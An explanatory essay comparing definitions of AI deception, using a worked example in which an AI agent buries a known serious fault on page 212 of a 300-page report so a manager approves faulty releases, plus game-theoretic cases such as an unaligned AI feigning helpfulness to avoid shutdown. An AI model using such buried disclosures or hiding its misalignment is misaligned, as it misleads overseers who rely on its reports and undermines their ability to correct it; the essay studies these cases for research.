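# Listener-relative definitions of deception for AI systems, and whether they catch a fact buried in a complete disclosure

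## What a listener-relative definition is, and an example to test it on

In ordinary speech, deceiving people means making them believe something false. Researchers who test AI systems need a more exact definition, because they have to decide whether a particular output, such as a chatbot's answer or a coding agent's account of its own work, was deceptive. They also can't rely much on psychology, because nobody has settled whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions.

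They can look in three places. They can check the sender's words: is the statement false? They can ask about the sender's mind: did the sender mean the recipient to end up believing something false? Or they can ask about the recipient: does this person now have worse beliefs, or make worse choices, because of the message? A definition that decides the matter by the effect on the recipient is a listener-relative definition. (The sender is whoever issues the message, and the recipient is whoever forms beliefs from it. Individual papers say speaker, signaller or deceiver for the one, and listener, receiver or target for the other.)

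All three questions get the same answer for a plain lie that works, but different answers for a true and complete message that its reader will not finish. Suppose an AI agent sends a manager a 300-page report on a new version of some software, and the report mentions once, on page 212, that the software has a serious fault. The report is a complete disclosure, meaning that it states every relevant fact truthfully somewhere, and it contains nothing false. The fault is a buried fact, meaning that the manager is unlikely to notice it there. The manager's inattention is predictable, meaning that the agent could foresee it when writing the report. The manager approves the faulty software.

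### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon surveys the older literature in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On the traditional definition, a person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The definition therefore requires both an intention in the sender and a false belief in the recipient. If the recipient isn't fooled, the sender has only attempted to deceive them. Lying is different, because a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

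Under a listener-relative definition, a statement can deceive whether or not it is true. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she also had a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino, Mary has deceived John without lying.

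A buried fact is harder to classify, because the manager may not have formed any new false belief. She thought the software was probably fine before the report came and still thinks so afterwards. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would still count this as deception, because they include "negative" deception, in which someone loses a true belief or never gains it, such as hiding a section of the newspaper so that another person will not learn of an earthquake. Mahon reports the objection that this only keeps a person ignorant, which is different from causing her to believe something false.

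The manager's situation better fits a middle case, in which someone is caused to keep a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. Many philosophers accept that this can be deception. Whether the manager would have given up her belief depends on what the agent would have sent instead. The situation used for this comparison is called the baseline, and much of the disagreement about buried facts is about the baseline.

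Some tests for AI systems stay close to the traditional view. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts withheld information as deceptive only where the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. Under rules like these, the verdict on the 300-page report depends on what evidence the evaluator has besides the report. An agent whose recorded reasoning includes the thought that nobody reads as far as page 212 would probably fail, while one that sent the same report without leaving such a record would probably pass.

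### Why truth tests pass a buried fact

A test that looks only at a message's words checks whether they conflict with the facts. A complete disclosure has no such conflict, so it always passes, however often readers notice the fault. The test ignores the length of the report and the position of the sentence that discloses the fault. Adding a check for omissions doesn't change the result, because the fault is disclosed on page 212.

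Current benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, mostly work this way. The judge in *DecepEval* (2026) may label behaviour deceptive only if it meets five conditions. One is that the message could mislead that particular recipient in a later decision. Another is that the agent's final answer, or a document the recipient can see, materially conflicts with an important truth. The buried fault doesn't meet that condition, and the judge never considers the manager's reading habits. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing chatbots, similarly looks for commitments that conflict with a set of reference facts or go beyond what those facts support. *AgentDecept* (2026) is less restrictive, since it asks whether what the agent told the user was materially misleading. But its rule for concealment assumes that a fact was withheld, and it is a stretch to call a printed sentence withheld.

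Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks in *From Hallucination to Scheming* and found that all of them tested fabrication, while 18% tested omission. Only three touched what they call pragmatic distortion, where technically true statements mislead through framing, selective emphasis or implication, and none made it the main focus. A buried fact probably fits best in this category. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) describes a misleading remark that a count of falsehoods did not flag. In a simulated consultation, cutting out carbohydrates really did raise the patient's energy, but the nutritionist said that many people find a balanced approach better for sustained energy. The remark led the patient away from the truth.

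Truth tests still have advantages. An evaluator can run them on a transcript without a theory of how people read, and they may also protect readers indirectly. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, discusses a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues in which users of a truthful system guard against subtler tricks by asking it, for example, whether an impartial auditor would call its last statement misleading. The manager could ask whether the software has a serious fault, and a truthful agent would have to say yes. Tarsney replies that readers of advertisements and political messages often cannot ask, and that an unwary user will not think to. This seems right for the manager too, because a manager who already suspected a fault on page 212 would have little need for protection from a report that buried it.

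### The release example

Comparing definitions properly requires an example with numbers. An AI agent reports to a manager on software releases, 20% of which have a serious fault. The agent chooses either a one-page note or a 300-page report and uses that format for every release, so the manager can't tell from the format alone which releases are faulty. If the agent uses the note, the manager notices any fault with probability 0.95. The report is true and complete, but it names a fault only once, on page 212, where the manager notices it with probability 0.05.

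The manager's beliefs are also probabilities, meaning degrees of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Before reading anything, she assigns a probability of 0.2 to there being a fault. Updating means changing that probability in response to evidence. If she notices a fault, she moves to 1, and if she notices nothing, she stays at 0.2 unless stated otherwise.

That last rule is a simplification, because noticing nothing is some evidence that there is no fault. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the manager should divide the chance that there is a fault and she misses it by the total chance that she notices nothing. After the long report this gives 0.19/0.99, or about 0.19, which is hardly a change. After the note it gives 0.01/0.81, or about 0.012. The simplification understates how reassured a careful reader should be by a clean one-page note,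 but it does not change what she does next.

Approving pays the manager 1 if the release is sound and −3 if it is faulty, and holding it back pays 0. Her expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If *p* is her probability of a fault, approving is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−3) = 1 − 4*p*,

which is above zero whenever *p* is below 0.25. At 0.2 she approves. The agent gets 1 for each approval, whatever the state of the software, and pays 0.1 for using the long format.

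| | One-page note | 300-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a faulty release gets approval | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Chance that any given release gets approval | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Agent's expected payoff | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Manager's expected payoff | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The agent does 0.08 better per release with the long report, and the manager does much worse. With no report, she would approve everything and average 0.20.

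The manager can lose even if she sees what the agent is doing. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, where neither gains by changing only their own plan. The long report is part of one. If the manager approves whenever she notices no fault, the agent does best to use the long format. If the agent uses the long format, a manager who knows all the numbers above but cannot read more closely still does best to approve when she notices no fault. She could threaten to hold every release that comes with a 300-page report, but once such a report arrives, carrying out the threat costs her money.

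The figure of 0.05 can arise in two ways. In an unread disclosure, the manager stops at page 40 and never sees the sentence, though she would have understood it at once. In an undecodable disclosure, she reads on page 212 that a rollback routine fails to restore index state after a partial write, but she doesn't realize that this is the serious fault. Both cases have the same payoffs but need different remedies. Moving the sentence to page 1 fixes only the first problem. The second requires plainer words or a more expert reader.

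### Functional definitions

Functional definitions of AI deception consider the effects of a system's behaviour and leave aside whether the system has a mind. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives an early one, which Shi and colleagues still follow. It defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than saying what is true. Park and colleagues apply this definition to true statements too. In Hoodwinked, a text game in which a hidden killer tries to avoid discovery, AI players who had killed someone would say how sad it was that Billy had died. The remark was not false, but such remarks made players who had not seen the murder less likely to identify the killer.

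Two parts of this definition fit the release example easily. The agent's choice of format is systematic, and it gains approvals from that choice. The requirement of a false belief is harder to apply. When a release is faulty and the manager misses the sentence, her credence stays at 0.2, where it was before she read the report. It is not obvious that a credence of 0.2 is a false belief, and if it is, the report did not cause it. The long report does not leave the manager worse informed than silence would have, whereas the remark about Billy did leave its hearers worse informed.

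Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, give a more formal version, with roots in the study of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

1. The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is rational given the receiver's belief, under some model of bounded rationality or decision-making.
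3. The receiver's belief is out of line with the signaller's own belief, even if it is not false.

A faulty release meets all the conditions when the manager doesn't notice the fault. The agent receives 1 if she approves, approving is rational when the probability of a fault is 0.2, and the agent knows of a fault to which she assigns only that probability. The definition therefore catches the buried fact, but it is too broad. It also catches the one-page note when the manager happens to miss the line, as she does with one faulty release in twenty, and few people would call that note deceptive.

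Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a system fabricates content by mistake. A deceptive signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the signaller, it recurs in similar situations, and it has a causal effect on what the receiver believes and does, which an experimenter could measure by intervening. The long format clearly has the first two features. The measured causal effect depends on what replaces the long report. Replacing it with the note cuts approvals of faulty releases from 95% to 5%, while replacing it with nothing raises them to 100%. The definition does not specify which replacement to use.

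Tarsney's definition is more purely listener-relative because it doesn't refer to the sender's gain. A statement is deceptive about some question if it tends to move the recipient's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has all the relevant available information and adequate time to think. For a faulty release, those conditions should bring the manager's probability of a fault close to 1. The long report moves her slightly in that direction, from 0.2 to 0.24 on average over faulty releases, compared with 0.96 for the note. By this standard the long report is unhelpful but not deceptive. I think the semi-ideal conditions do describe her predicament well, since the 300 pages give her the information but leave her too little time to think about it.

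Another functional definition closes the gap differently. Berger's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* quotes an account by Dung on which an entity can deceive if its behaviour causes false beliefs, or a failure to acquire some true ones, because that serves its goals. The second case is Chisholm and Feehan's negative deception again, and it covers the manager who never learns of the fault, if we attribute her not learning of it to the format.

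### Four choices that separate the definitions

These verdicts conflict even though the agent, the manager and the report stay the same. The verdict depends largely on what counts as observed. If the manager counts as knowing everything in a report delivered to her, she knew about the fault and approved the release anyway, so nobody deceived her. If only the sentences she notices count, she was unaware of 95 faults in 100. A disclosure she can't decode is harder to classify, because she saw the sentence but learned nothing from it.

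Changing only the baseline can reverse the verdict. The long report raises the manager's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.23 compared with silence, but lowers it from 0.77 to 0.23 compared with the one-page note. The economist Joel Sobel's definition, for example, uses a clearer message as the baseline. A shorter message is not always clearer, however. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT. Over-simplification was the kind of deceptive information respondents reported most often, at 53.64%.

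A listener-relative definition also needs a recipient model, which is a set of assumptions about what the recipient notices, how her beliefs change and how she then acts. A naive recipient, who takes in every statement and believes it, would read page 212 and hold the release, so the long report would work as well for her as the note. The manager in the example notices one fault in twenty. A sender who could foresee that seems to have little excuse for assuming a naive recipient, but the definition still has to specify which recipient it means.

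Finally, definitions differ on whether deception requires intention. Causal games, a kind of diagram of decisions and their effects, offer a formal test for intention. Suppose the agent uses 300 pages only because a company template requires it. If deception requires intention, the agent did not deceive anyone, even though the manager still approves 95% of the faulty releases. Thormann (2026), in a longer draft of the paper that Berger's abstract summarises, objects that behavioural definitions do not consistently separate deception from error, and would add states that work like beliefs and desires. Zhan and colleagues study "banal" deception, which needs no motive in the system and arises from the biases of its users and the setting.

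## Causal games: when a sender has an incentive to deceive

Whether the agent deceived the manager depends partly on what she is taken to have observed. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define deception in a way that makes this choice explicit, because anyone who applies the definition must first draw a diagram showing what each party knows. The definition is functional, meaning that it depends only on how the sender's conduct changes what the recipient does. It also applies to a whole game rather than a single message, so it determines whether an agent has an incentive to deceive the manager about faults.

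### Influence diagrams and observation edges

A multi-agent influence diagram represents a game as nodes joined by arrows. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, proposed it as a compact alternative to the game tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of moves. A chance node stands for something no player chooses, such as whether a release has a fault. A decision node stands for a player's choice, and a utility node for a player's payoff.

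An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the value at the arrow's start. An arrow into a decision node, called an observation edge, means that the player knows the value at the arrow's start when choosing. Without that edge, the player doesn't know the value. In an example from Hammond, Fox and colleagues' *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), an automated hiring system receives a worker's education as an input but not whether the worker is lazy. They call a diagram a causal game when its arrows represent causes, which lets a modeller ask what would happen if someone changed part of the game.

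An observation edge is either present or absent, so it can't represent a 5% chance of knowing something. To model partial knowledge, a modeller has to add another node that the player can observe. Koller and Milch do this in their first example, in which Alice may poison a tree in Bob's yard because it blocks her view of the ocean. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can tell whether it is getting sick. His decision about calling a tree doctor therefore has an observation edge from the tree's health and none from the poisoning.

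A policy is a rule that fixes a player's choice for everything the player might observe. It is a best response if no other policy would earn that player more, given the other players' policies. When every player's policy is a best response, the game is in Nash equilibrium, which is what "equilibrium" meant in the release example.

### The shutdown game

Ward and colleagues explain their definitions with a game between an AI and a human who can switch it off. The AI is either aligned with the human's preferences (*v* = 1) or unaligned (*v* = −1), with equal chances. The AI knows which, and the human does not. The AI then helps humans (*a* = 1) or doesn't (*a* = −1). The human sees this and either leaves the AI running (*h* = 1) or shuts it down (*h* = −1). The payoffs are:

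AI: *v* × *a* + 10 × *h*

H: *v* × *h*

An unaligned AI mildly prefers not to help, but both aligned and unaligned AIs care far more about staying on. The human gains by leaving an aligned AI on and by shutting down an unaligned one.

If the AI helps only when it is aligned, the human's best response is to shut it down whenever it doesn't help. But an unaligned AI then gets 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses to help and −1 + 10 = 9 if it helps. So both types help, the human never shuts the AI down, and this is an equilibrium. The human averages 0, because half of the AIs left running are unaligned. A human who could see the AI's type would average 1.

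### From influence to deception

Under the first definition, a sender has an influence incentive over a variable at an equilibrium if some policy that is worse for the sender would have changed the variable's value, once the other players had responded to that policy as well as they could. In the shutdown game, helping only when aligned is a worse policy for the AI, and the human would respond by shutting it down half the time. At the equilibrium the human never shuts it down, so the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision.

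A sender can influence a recipient through rewards and threats as well as through information. To isolate information, Ward and colleagues compare the game with an altered version that adds an observation edge from the variable in question to the recipient's decision. The sender has a signalling incentive about that variable if it has an influence incentive in the original game but at no equilibrium of the altered one. A human who sees the AI's type shuts it down if and only if it is unaligned, whatever it does, so the AI's influence disappears in the altered game and it has a signalling incentive. The name is slightly misleading, since an AI that always helps conveys nothing about its type, but Ward and colleagues intentionally include incentives to keep the recipient uninformed.

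A deception incentive requires a signalling incentive and a recipient who acts differently at the equilibrium from how she would act if she could observe the variable while the sender kept to the same policy. The human in the shutdown game leaves every AI running, but would leave only half of them running if their types were visible, so the AI has an incentive to deceive. The two patterns of choice are compared case by case and count as the same only if the probability that they differ is zero, so a recipient who shut down the right number of AIs but picked the wrong ones would still be acting differently.

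A sender's policy is truthful about a variable if the recipient acts as though she had observed that variable, whichever best responses the other players choose. A policy of printing only true sentences can fail this test, because truthfulness here depends on the effect on the recipient. Ward and colleagues prove that, in a two-player game with a signalling incentive, the sender has a deception incentive exactly when its equilibrium policy is not truthful.

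This equivalence can fail when there is a third player. For example, a reviewer might read all 300 pages and be equally well off telling the manager about a fault or keeping quiet. If the reviewer tells her, she acts as an informed person would, and the agent has no deception incentive. The agent's policy still isn't truthful, because she would miss most faults if the reviewer kept quiet.

### Two results about observing the truth

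Proposition 1 in the paper states that if the recipient observes a variable at each of her decisions, nobody has an incentive to signal it to her. Adding an edge that is already there leaves the game unchanged, so a signalling incentive would require the sender both to have and to lack an influence incentive in the same game. Deception requires a signalling incentive, so nobody can have an incentive to deceive her about that variable either.

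This follows entirely from the definition and is not evidence about how people read. A modeller who draws an observation edge from a fact to a recipient rules out deception about that fact before considering how the sender presented it.

The second result is a theorem that the recipient gets her highest expected payoff when the sender's policy is truthful, provided the sender's choice affects her payoff only by affecting what she does. This is because a person with an extra observation can always ignore it and act as before, so having it can't lower the best she can do. In the shutdown game, a truthful policy would raise the human's payoff from 0 to 1.

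The condition requires that the AI's behaviour not directly change the human's payoff, though the behaviour may help to predict that payoff by revealing the AI's type. A note that takes so long to prepare that the delay harms the manager more than the information helps would violate the condition. In the release example, the choice of format directly reduces only the agent's payoff, so the theorem applies.

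### An answer in coordinates and a report that never arrives

Two of the paper's other examples come close to a disclosure that its recipient can't use. One adapts the SmartVault, a building that an AI operates to protect a diamond. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) invented it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to study how people might get an AI to report what it knows. In Ward and colleagues' smaller game, the diamond is in the vault with probability one half, and the AI knows whether it is there. The AI can state this plainly or give an accurate prediction in "incomprehensibly precise coordinates". The human then guesses where the diamond is and gets 1 for a correct guess.

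The AI gets a reward of 1 for the accurate prediction and 0 for anything else, so it always gives the coordinates. The human learns nothing from them and is right half the time. A plain answer would make the human right every time, and a human who could see the diamond would have no use for the AI's answer. The AI therefore has an incentive to deceive as a side effect of being rewarded for accuracy, although it gains nothing from the human's mistakes.

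Ward and colleagues assume in this model that the human fails to understand. At an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, so the human responds as if they knew how the AI chooses its answers. If the AI gave one set of coordinates when the diamond was in the vault and another when it was gone, the human's best response would be to take the first set to mean "in the vault". Ward and colleagues prevent this by making "accurate prediction" the same action wherever the diamond is.

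In the original report, Christiano and colleagues describe a model that might record what is at each (x, y, z) position, and a simple function that would go through those positions to work out whether the diamond is inside the SmartVault. The smaller game leaves out that function, so it does not model how much a particular reader could decode.

In the other example, the sender controls whether information arrives at all. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, call this pattern revealing-denying. One agent can let information reach another or block it, and so make the other more or less certain when she decides. In Ward and colleagues' version, a human wants to launch nuclear missiles if and only if an attack is coming, while an AI never wants a launch. The AI decides whether an intelligence report reaches the human, without knowing its contents.

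The AI's behavior depends on *p*, the probability that the report warns of an attack, although its goal stays the same. If *p* is below 0.5, a human who hasn't seen the report won't launch, so the AI withholds it and has an incentive to deceive. If *p* is above 0.5, a human who hasn't seen the report will launch. The AI then delivers the report, because this reduces the probability of a launch from 1 to *p*, and it has no incentive to deceive.

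The release example has a similar structure. The agent chooses the same format whether or not there is a fault, but the format affects how likely the manager is to learn of one. But here the agent always delivers the report, and the report always mentions any fault.

### If the manager observes the fault

Applying the definition to the release example requires a diagram. The fault is a chance node, the agent's decision is the format, and the manager's decision is whether to approve. She can see which format she received. No arrow runs from the fault to the format, because the agent uses one format for every release.

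Suppose the modeller draws an observation edge from the fault to the manager's decision, because the report states the fault and the manager has the report. The manager then holds back every faulty release and approves every sound one, so she approves 80% of releases under either format. By Proposition 1, the agent has no incentive to deceive her about faults.

The agent's best choice in this game is the one-page note, which earns it 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the 300-page report. The extra pages cost the agent money and bring it no benefit. A modeller should therefore be suspicious of the diagram, since it gives the agent no reason for the behaviour it was supposed to help assess.

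A modeller can easily produce this result by accident. She might add a node for the report's text and draw an observation edge from it to the manager, intending the edge to show only that the manager received the text. Players in these games draw every inference that their observations allow, so a manager who observes a complete text also knows about the fault. The format again makes no difference to her decision.

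### If the manager observes only what she notices

The other diagram treats the fault as Koller and Milch treat the poisoning of the tree. It has a chance node, "noticed", with arrows from the fault and the format. If the release is faulty, the node's value is "yes" with probability 0.95 under the note and 0.05 under the long report. If the release is sound, the value is always "no". The manager observes this node and the format but does not observe the fault directly. The verdict then follows in four steps.

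1. **Equilibrium.** Take the equilibrium already described, in which the agent uses the long report and the manager approves whenever she notices nothing. Her probability of a fault is then 0.19 / 0.99, or about 0.192, which is still below her cut-off of 0.25. She approves 99% of releases.

2. **Influence incentive.** The note is a worse policy for the agent. If the agent used it, the manager would still approve whenever she noticed nothing, but she would notice far more and approve only 81% of releases. Her decisions would change, so the agent has an incentive to influence them.

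3. **Signalling incentive.** Now add an observation edge from the fault to her decision. She approves the sound 80% under either format. The agent's influence has gone, so it has a signalling incentive.

4. **Deception incentive.** Keep the agent's policy fixed at the long report and compare the manager's decisions with and without the added edge. She approves 99% of releases without it and 80% with it. The two differ, so the agent has an incentive to deceive her about faults.

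| | Manager sees the fault directly | One-page note | 300-page report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of releases she approves | 80% | 81% | 99% |
| Share where her choice differs from an informed one | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Her probability of a fault when she approves | 0 | 0.012 | 0.192 |
| Her expected payoff | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The derivation holds even though the manager is right about the odds. She believes that 19.2% of the releases she approves after a long report are faulty, and that is the true rate. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, point out that influence diagrams assume all players share correct beliefs about the game and about one another. The manager knows how many faults she misses, so under this definition the agent has an incentive to deceive a person whose probabilities are all correct.

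A real manager may well be more confident. Suppose she thinks she would notice 95% of faults in a report of any length. If she read the 300 pages and noticed no fault, she would put the probability of a fault at 0.012, about a sixteenth of the true figure. With the payoffs in the example, she makes the same decisions as before, so a definition based only on actions gives the same result for her as for the manager who knows her limits.

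The two managers would behave differently if approving a faulty release carried a penalty of 9 instead of 3. Each would then approve only if she put the probability of a fault below 0.1. The manager who knew her limits would hold every release that came with a long report, so the agent would do best to switch to the note. The overconfident manager would keep approving, so the agent would stay with the long report. Foxabbott and colleagues extend influence diagrams to players who are wrong about the game they are in, and a modeller could use this extension to represent the overconfident manager. The 2022 definition uses ordinary diagrams, so it leaves out the kind of reader a long report is most likely to fool.

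The definition also counts small failures. If 30% of releases were faulty, a manager who noticed nothing in a long report would put the probability of a fault at about 0.289 and hold the release, so the agent would choose the note for its own benefit. With the note, she would approve 71.5% of releases, compared with 70% if she saw the faults directly. Because those figures differ, the agent still has a deception incentive, even though the note is its clearest format. A tolerance could separate a gap of 1.5 percentage points from one of 19, but Ward and colleagues don't set one.

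The verdict applies to a particular equilibrium, and a game may have several. In another equilibrium of this game, the agent uses the note because the manager threatens to hold every release that comes with a long report. This can be a Nash equilibrium even if she wouldn't carry out the threat, because she never has to act on it. Ward and colleagues plan to use stricter kinds of equilibrium to select the more rational ones.

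The biggest difference, though, comes from a single arrow, which determines whether the same agent, sending the same report to the same manager, has an incentive to deceive her. The definition takes the diagram as given, so it can't be used to decide which version is right. Koller and Milch's account of an observation edge favours the version with the "noticed" node, since they reserve the edge for values that the player knows when choosing, and the manager doesn't know about most of the faults. The other version would be natural for a recipient like Hammond and colleagues' hiring system, where receiving a value as an input and having it available for the decision are practically the same thing. But a human reader can receive a report without taking in everything in it, so deciding where the edge goes for the manager requires either evidence about how she reads or a rule about what she ought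 to have read.

The undecodable version of the report raises the same problem. Renaming the node "understood" and keeping its probability at 0.05 leaves the equilibrium and the deception incentive unchanged. Adding an edge from the fault to her decision removes the incentive, even if she studied page 212 for an hour without understanding it.

### A general definition and its costs

Ward and colleagues describe the generality of their definition as both a strength and a weakness. It covers telling falsehoods, omitting information and denying access to information that the sender doesn't have. A guarantee that a system has no incentive to deceive would therefore rule out a great deal, which is what they want for safety-critical uses. But they note that a more specific definition could characterise an agent's behaviour more precisely. Theirs gives the same label to the AI that hides its type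 to avoid shutdown and the AI that gives coordinates because it is rewarded for accuracy. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly argues that Park and colleagues' behavioural definition can be useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did.

Under the company template, the manager misses 95% of the faults whether or not the agent can choose another format, but the deception-incentive label differs between the two cases. If the template leaves the agent only one possible format, there is no worse policy to compare with, so the agent has no influence incentive and no deception incentive. If the agent can choose, but its reward depends only on following the template, the game works like the SmartVault, and the agent has an incentive to deceive even though it is indifferent to approvals.

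Ward and colleagues consider separating truthfulness, which means accurately signalling the facts, from honesty, which means accurately signalling what the agent has itself observed. Under a definition based on honesty, the AI in the nuclear example would not count as deceptive, because it never saw the report it withheld. The agent in the release example might not count as deceptive either if it settled on 300 pages before it found any fault, so the modeller would also have to decide whether to include an edge from the fault to the format. They note that honesty gives weaker protection, since a system could satisfy some versions of it by manipulating its own beliefs.

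They also suggest separating influence an agent intends from influence that is only a side effect. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition that takes up this idea. It requires that the sender intentionally cause the recipient's decision and that the recipient hold a false belief.

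## Causal games: when a false belief is intended

The definition that requires intention comes from Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. A sender deceives a recipient about a proposition if three conditions hold:

1. The sender intends to bring about the recipient's decision.
2. The recipient believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

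They follow the philosopher Thomas Carson. Cohen (2018) quotes his definition in full in *Manipulation and Deception*. Carson includes causing someone to persist in a false belief, so the definition can apply to a manager who already thought the software was fine. The third condition is also weaker than in the traditional definition, because the deceiver doesn't have to think the proposition is false and can have no opinion about it.

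In a structural causal game, a random draw at the start settles every chance event, and the players' policies determine everything else. A modeller can therefore analyse a single play of the game, such as one faulty release, whereas the 2022 definition applied to the whole game. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention by what the players do and what they would do if the game were altered.

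### Belief as acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it, which roughly means acting as if one knew it was true. Ward and colleagues use acceptance as their test of belief, arguing that it is the relevant notion for agents with incentives to influence each other's behaviour. A player believes a proposition if they act as though they knew it was true and would have acted differently had they known it was false. Without the second requirement, an observer couldn't infer the belief from behaviour. The requirement also means that a manager who would approve a release even with a known fault has no belief about faults, so nobody can deceive her about them.

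The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

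In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get 1 by retreating and being attacked. Seeing a defence tells the target nothing about the signaller's strength, but not attacking is the right choice nine times out of ten.

The target therefore never attacks. It would not attack a signaller it knew to be strong, but it would attack one it knew to be weak. By the acceptance test, it always believes the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

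### The test of intention

A sender intends to influence a variable if that influence was the reason for the sender's choice. To test this, a modeller supposes that the effect would have happened anyway and asks whether the sender would still have made the same choice. In the war game, the alternative to always defending is an honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. The signaller's average payoffs are:

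| | Always defend | Honest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Target attacks if the signaller retreats | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Target never attacks, whatever the signaller does | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The signaller prefers to be honest when its safety is certain, so it was defending to prevent an attack, and the first condition holds. The third condition holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Therefore, whenever the signaller is weak, it deceives the target.

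The test adapts one from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but would have planted it even if it had no effect on Sibella, so he intends only Rufus's death.

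A simple version of the test fails if Louis wants both of them dead. Either death is reason enough to plant the bomb, so removing just one as a reason doesn't change his choice, and he seems to intend neither. Halpern therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed whatever Louis did, would make some other action at least as good as planting the bomb. That set contains both deaths, so Louis intends both.

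### The submarine and the umpire

Ward and colleagues give two further examples of what the conditions are meant to exclude. In the first, a submarine crew must tell another submarine where a minefield is. They report the location honestly, but noise corrupts the message and the second crew forms a false belief. The first crew intended to influence the other's course, but this does not meet the first condition, because Ward and colleagues add that an agent intends the best possible outcome of whatever it influences. The first crew was not trying to bring about a course based on a garbled message. Halpern similarly describes a surgeon who performs a risky operation in which the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

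In the second example, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate calls a ball "in" when it was out. The umpire intends the player to believe the call, and the player's belief is false. The third condition rules out deception because the umpire believes the call too. A behavioural test of belief gives the same result, since an umpire who knew that the ball was out would have called it out.

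### Applying the conditions to the long report

Suppose a release is faulty and the manager misses the sentence on page 212. She approves the release, as she would if she knew it had no fault, but would have held it if she had known about the fault. She therefore accepts the false proposition "there is no fault", which happens on 19% of all releases. Drawing an observation edge from the fault to her decision would remove the false belief, just as it removed the deception incentive. The agent chooses the same format whether or not there is a fault, so it doesn't count as believing that there is none.

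The remaining condition is intention. The agent actually earns 0.89 per release with the long report and 0.81 with the note. If the manager were certain to approve, the agent would earn 0.9 with the long report and 1 with the note, because the extra pages reduce its payoff by 0.1. It would then send the note. The agent was therefore using the 300 pages to get approval, which it wants even when the release is faulty. All three conditions hold, so the report is deceptive even though it is true and complete.

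The 2023 definition also handles the one-page note better than the 2022 definition did. Under the 2022 definition, the agent had an incentive to deceive even when 30% of releases were faulty and it sent the note. Under the 2023 definition, an agent whose note gets a faulty release approved has not deceived her, because it would still choose the note, which takes less effort, if approval were certain.

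It also does not classify an agent as deceptive if the agent is rewarded only for following the company template, because that agent would send 300 pages whether or not approval was certain.

### When the long format costs nothing

The argument for intention relied on the long report costing the agent 0.1. Changing who pays for the extra work changes the result, although the manager still approves 95% of faulty releases in every row of this table:

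| Cost to the agent | Actual payoff: long report / note | If approval were certain: long report / note | Would the agent switch to the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long report costs 0.1 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.9 / 1 | Yes |
| Neither costs anything | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1 / 1 | Indifferent |
| Note costs 0.1 | 0.99 / 0.71 | 1 / 0.9 | No |

In the second row, the verdict depends on the test's wording. Ward and colleagues ask whether the agent "would have made another decision", and an indifferent agent might or might not. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, uses a looser test, which an indifferent agent meets because it "would not mind choosing an alternative policy". The agent also meets Halpern's condition for intention, which requires only that some alternative become at least as good.

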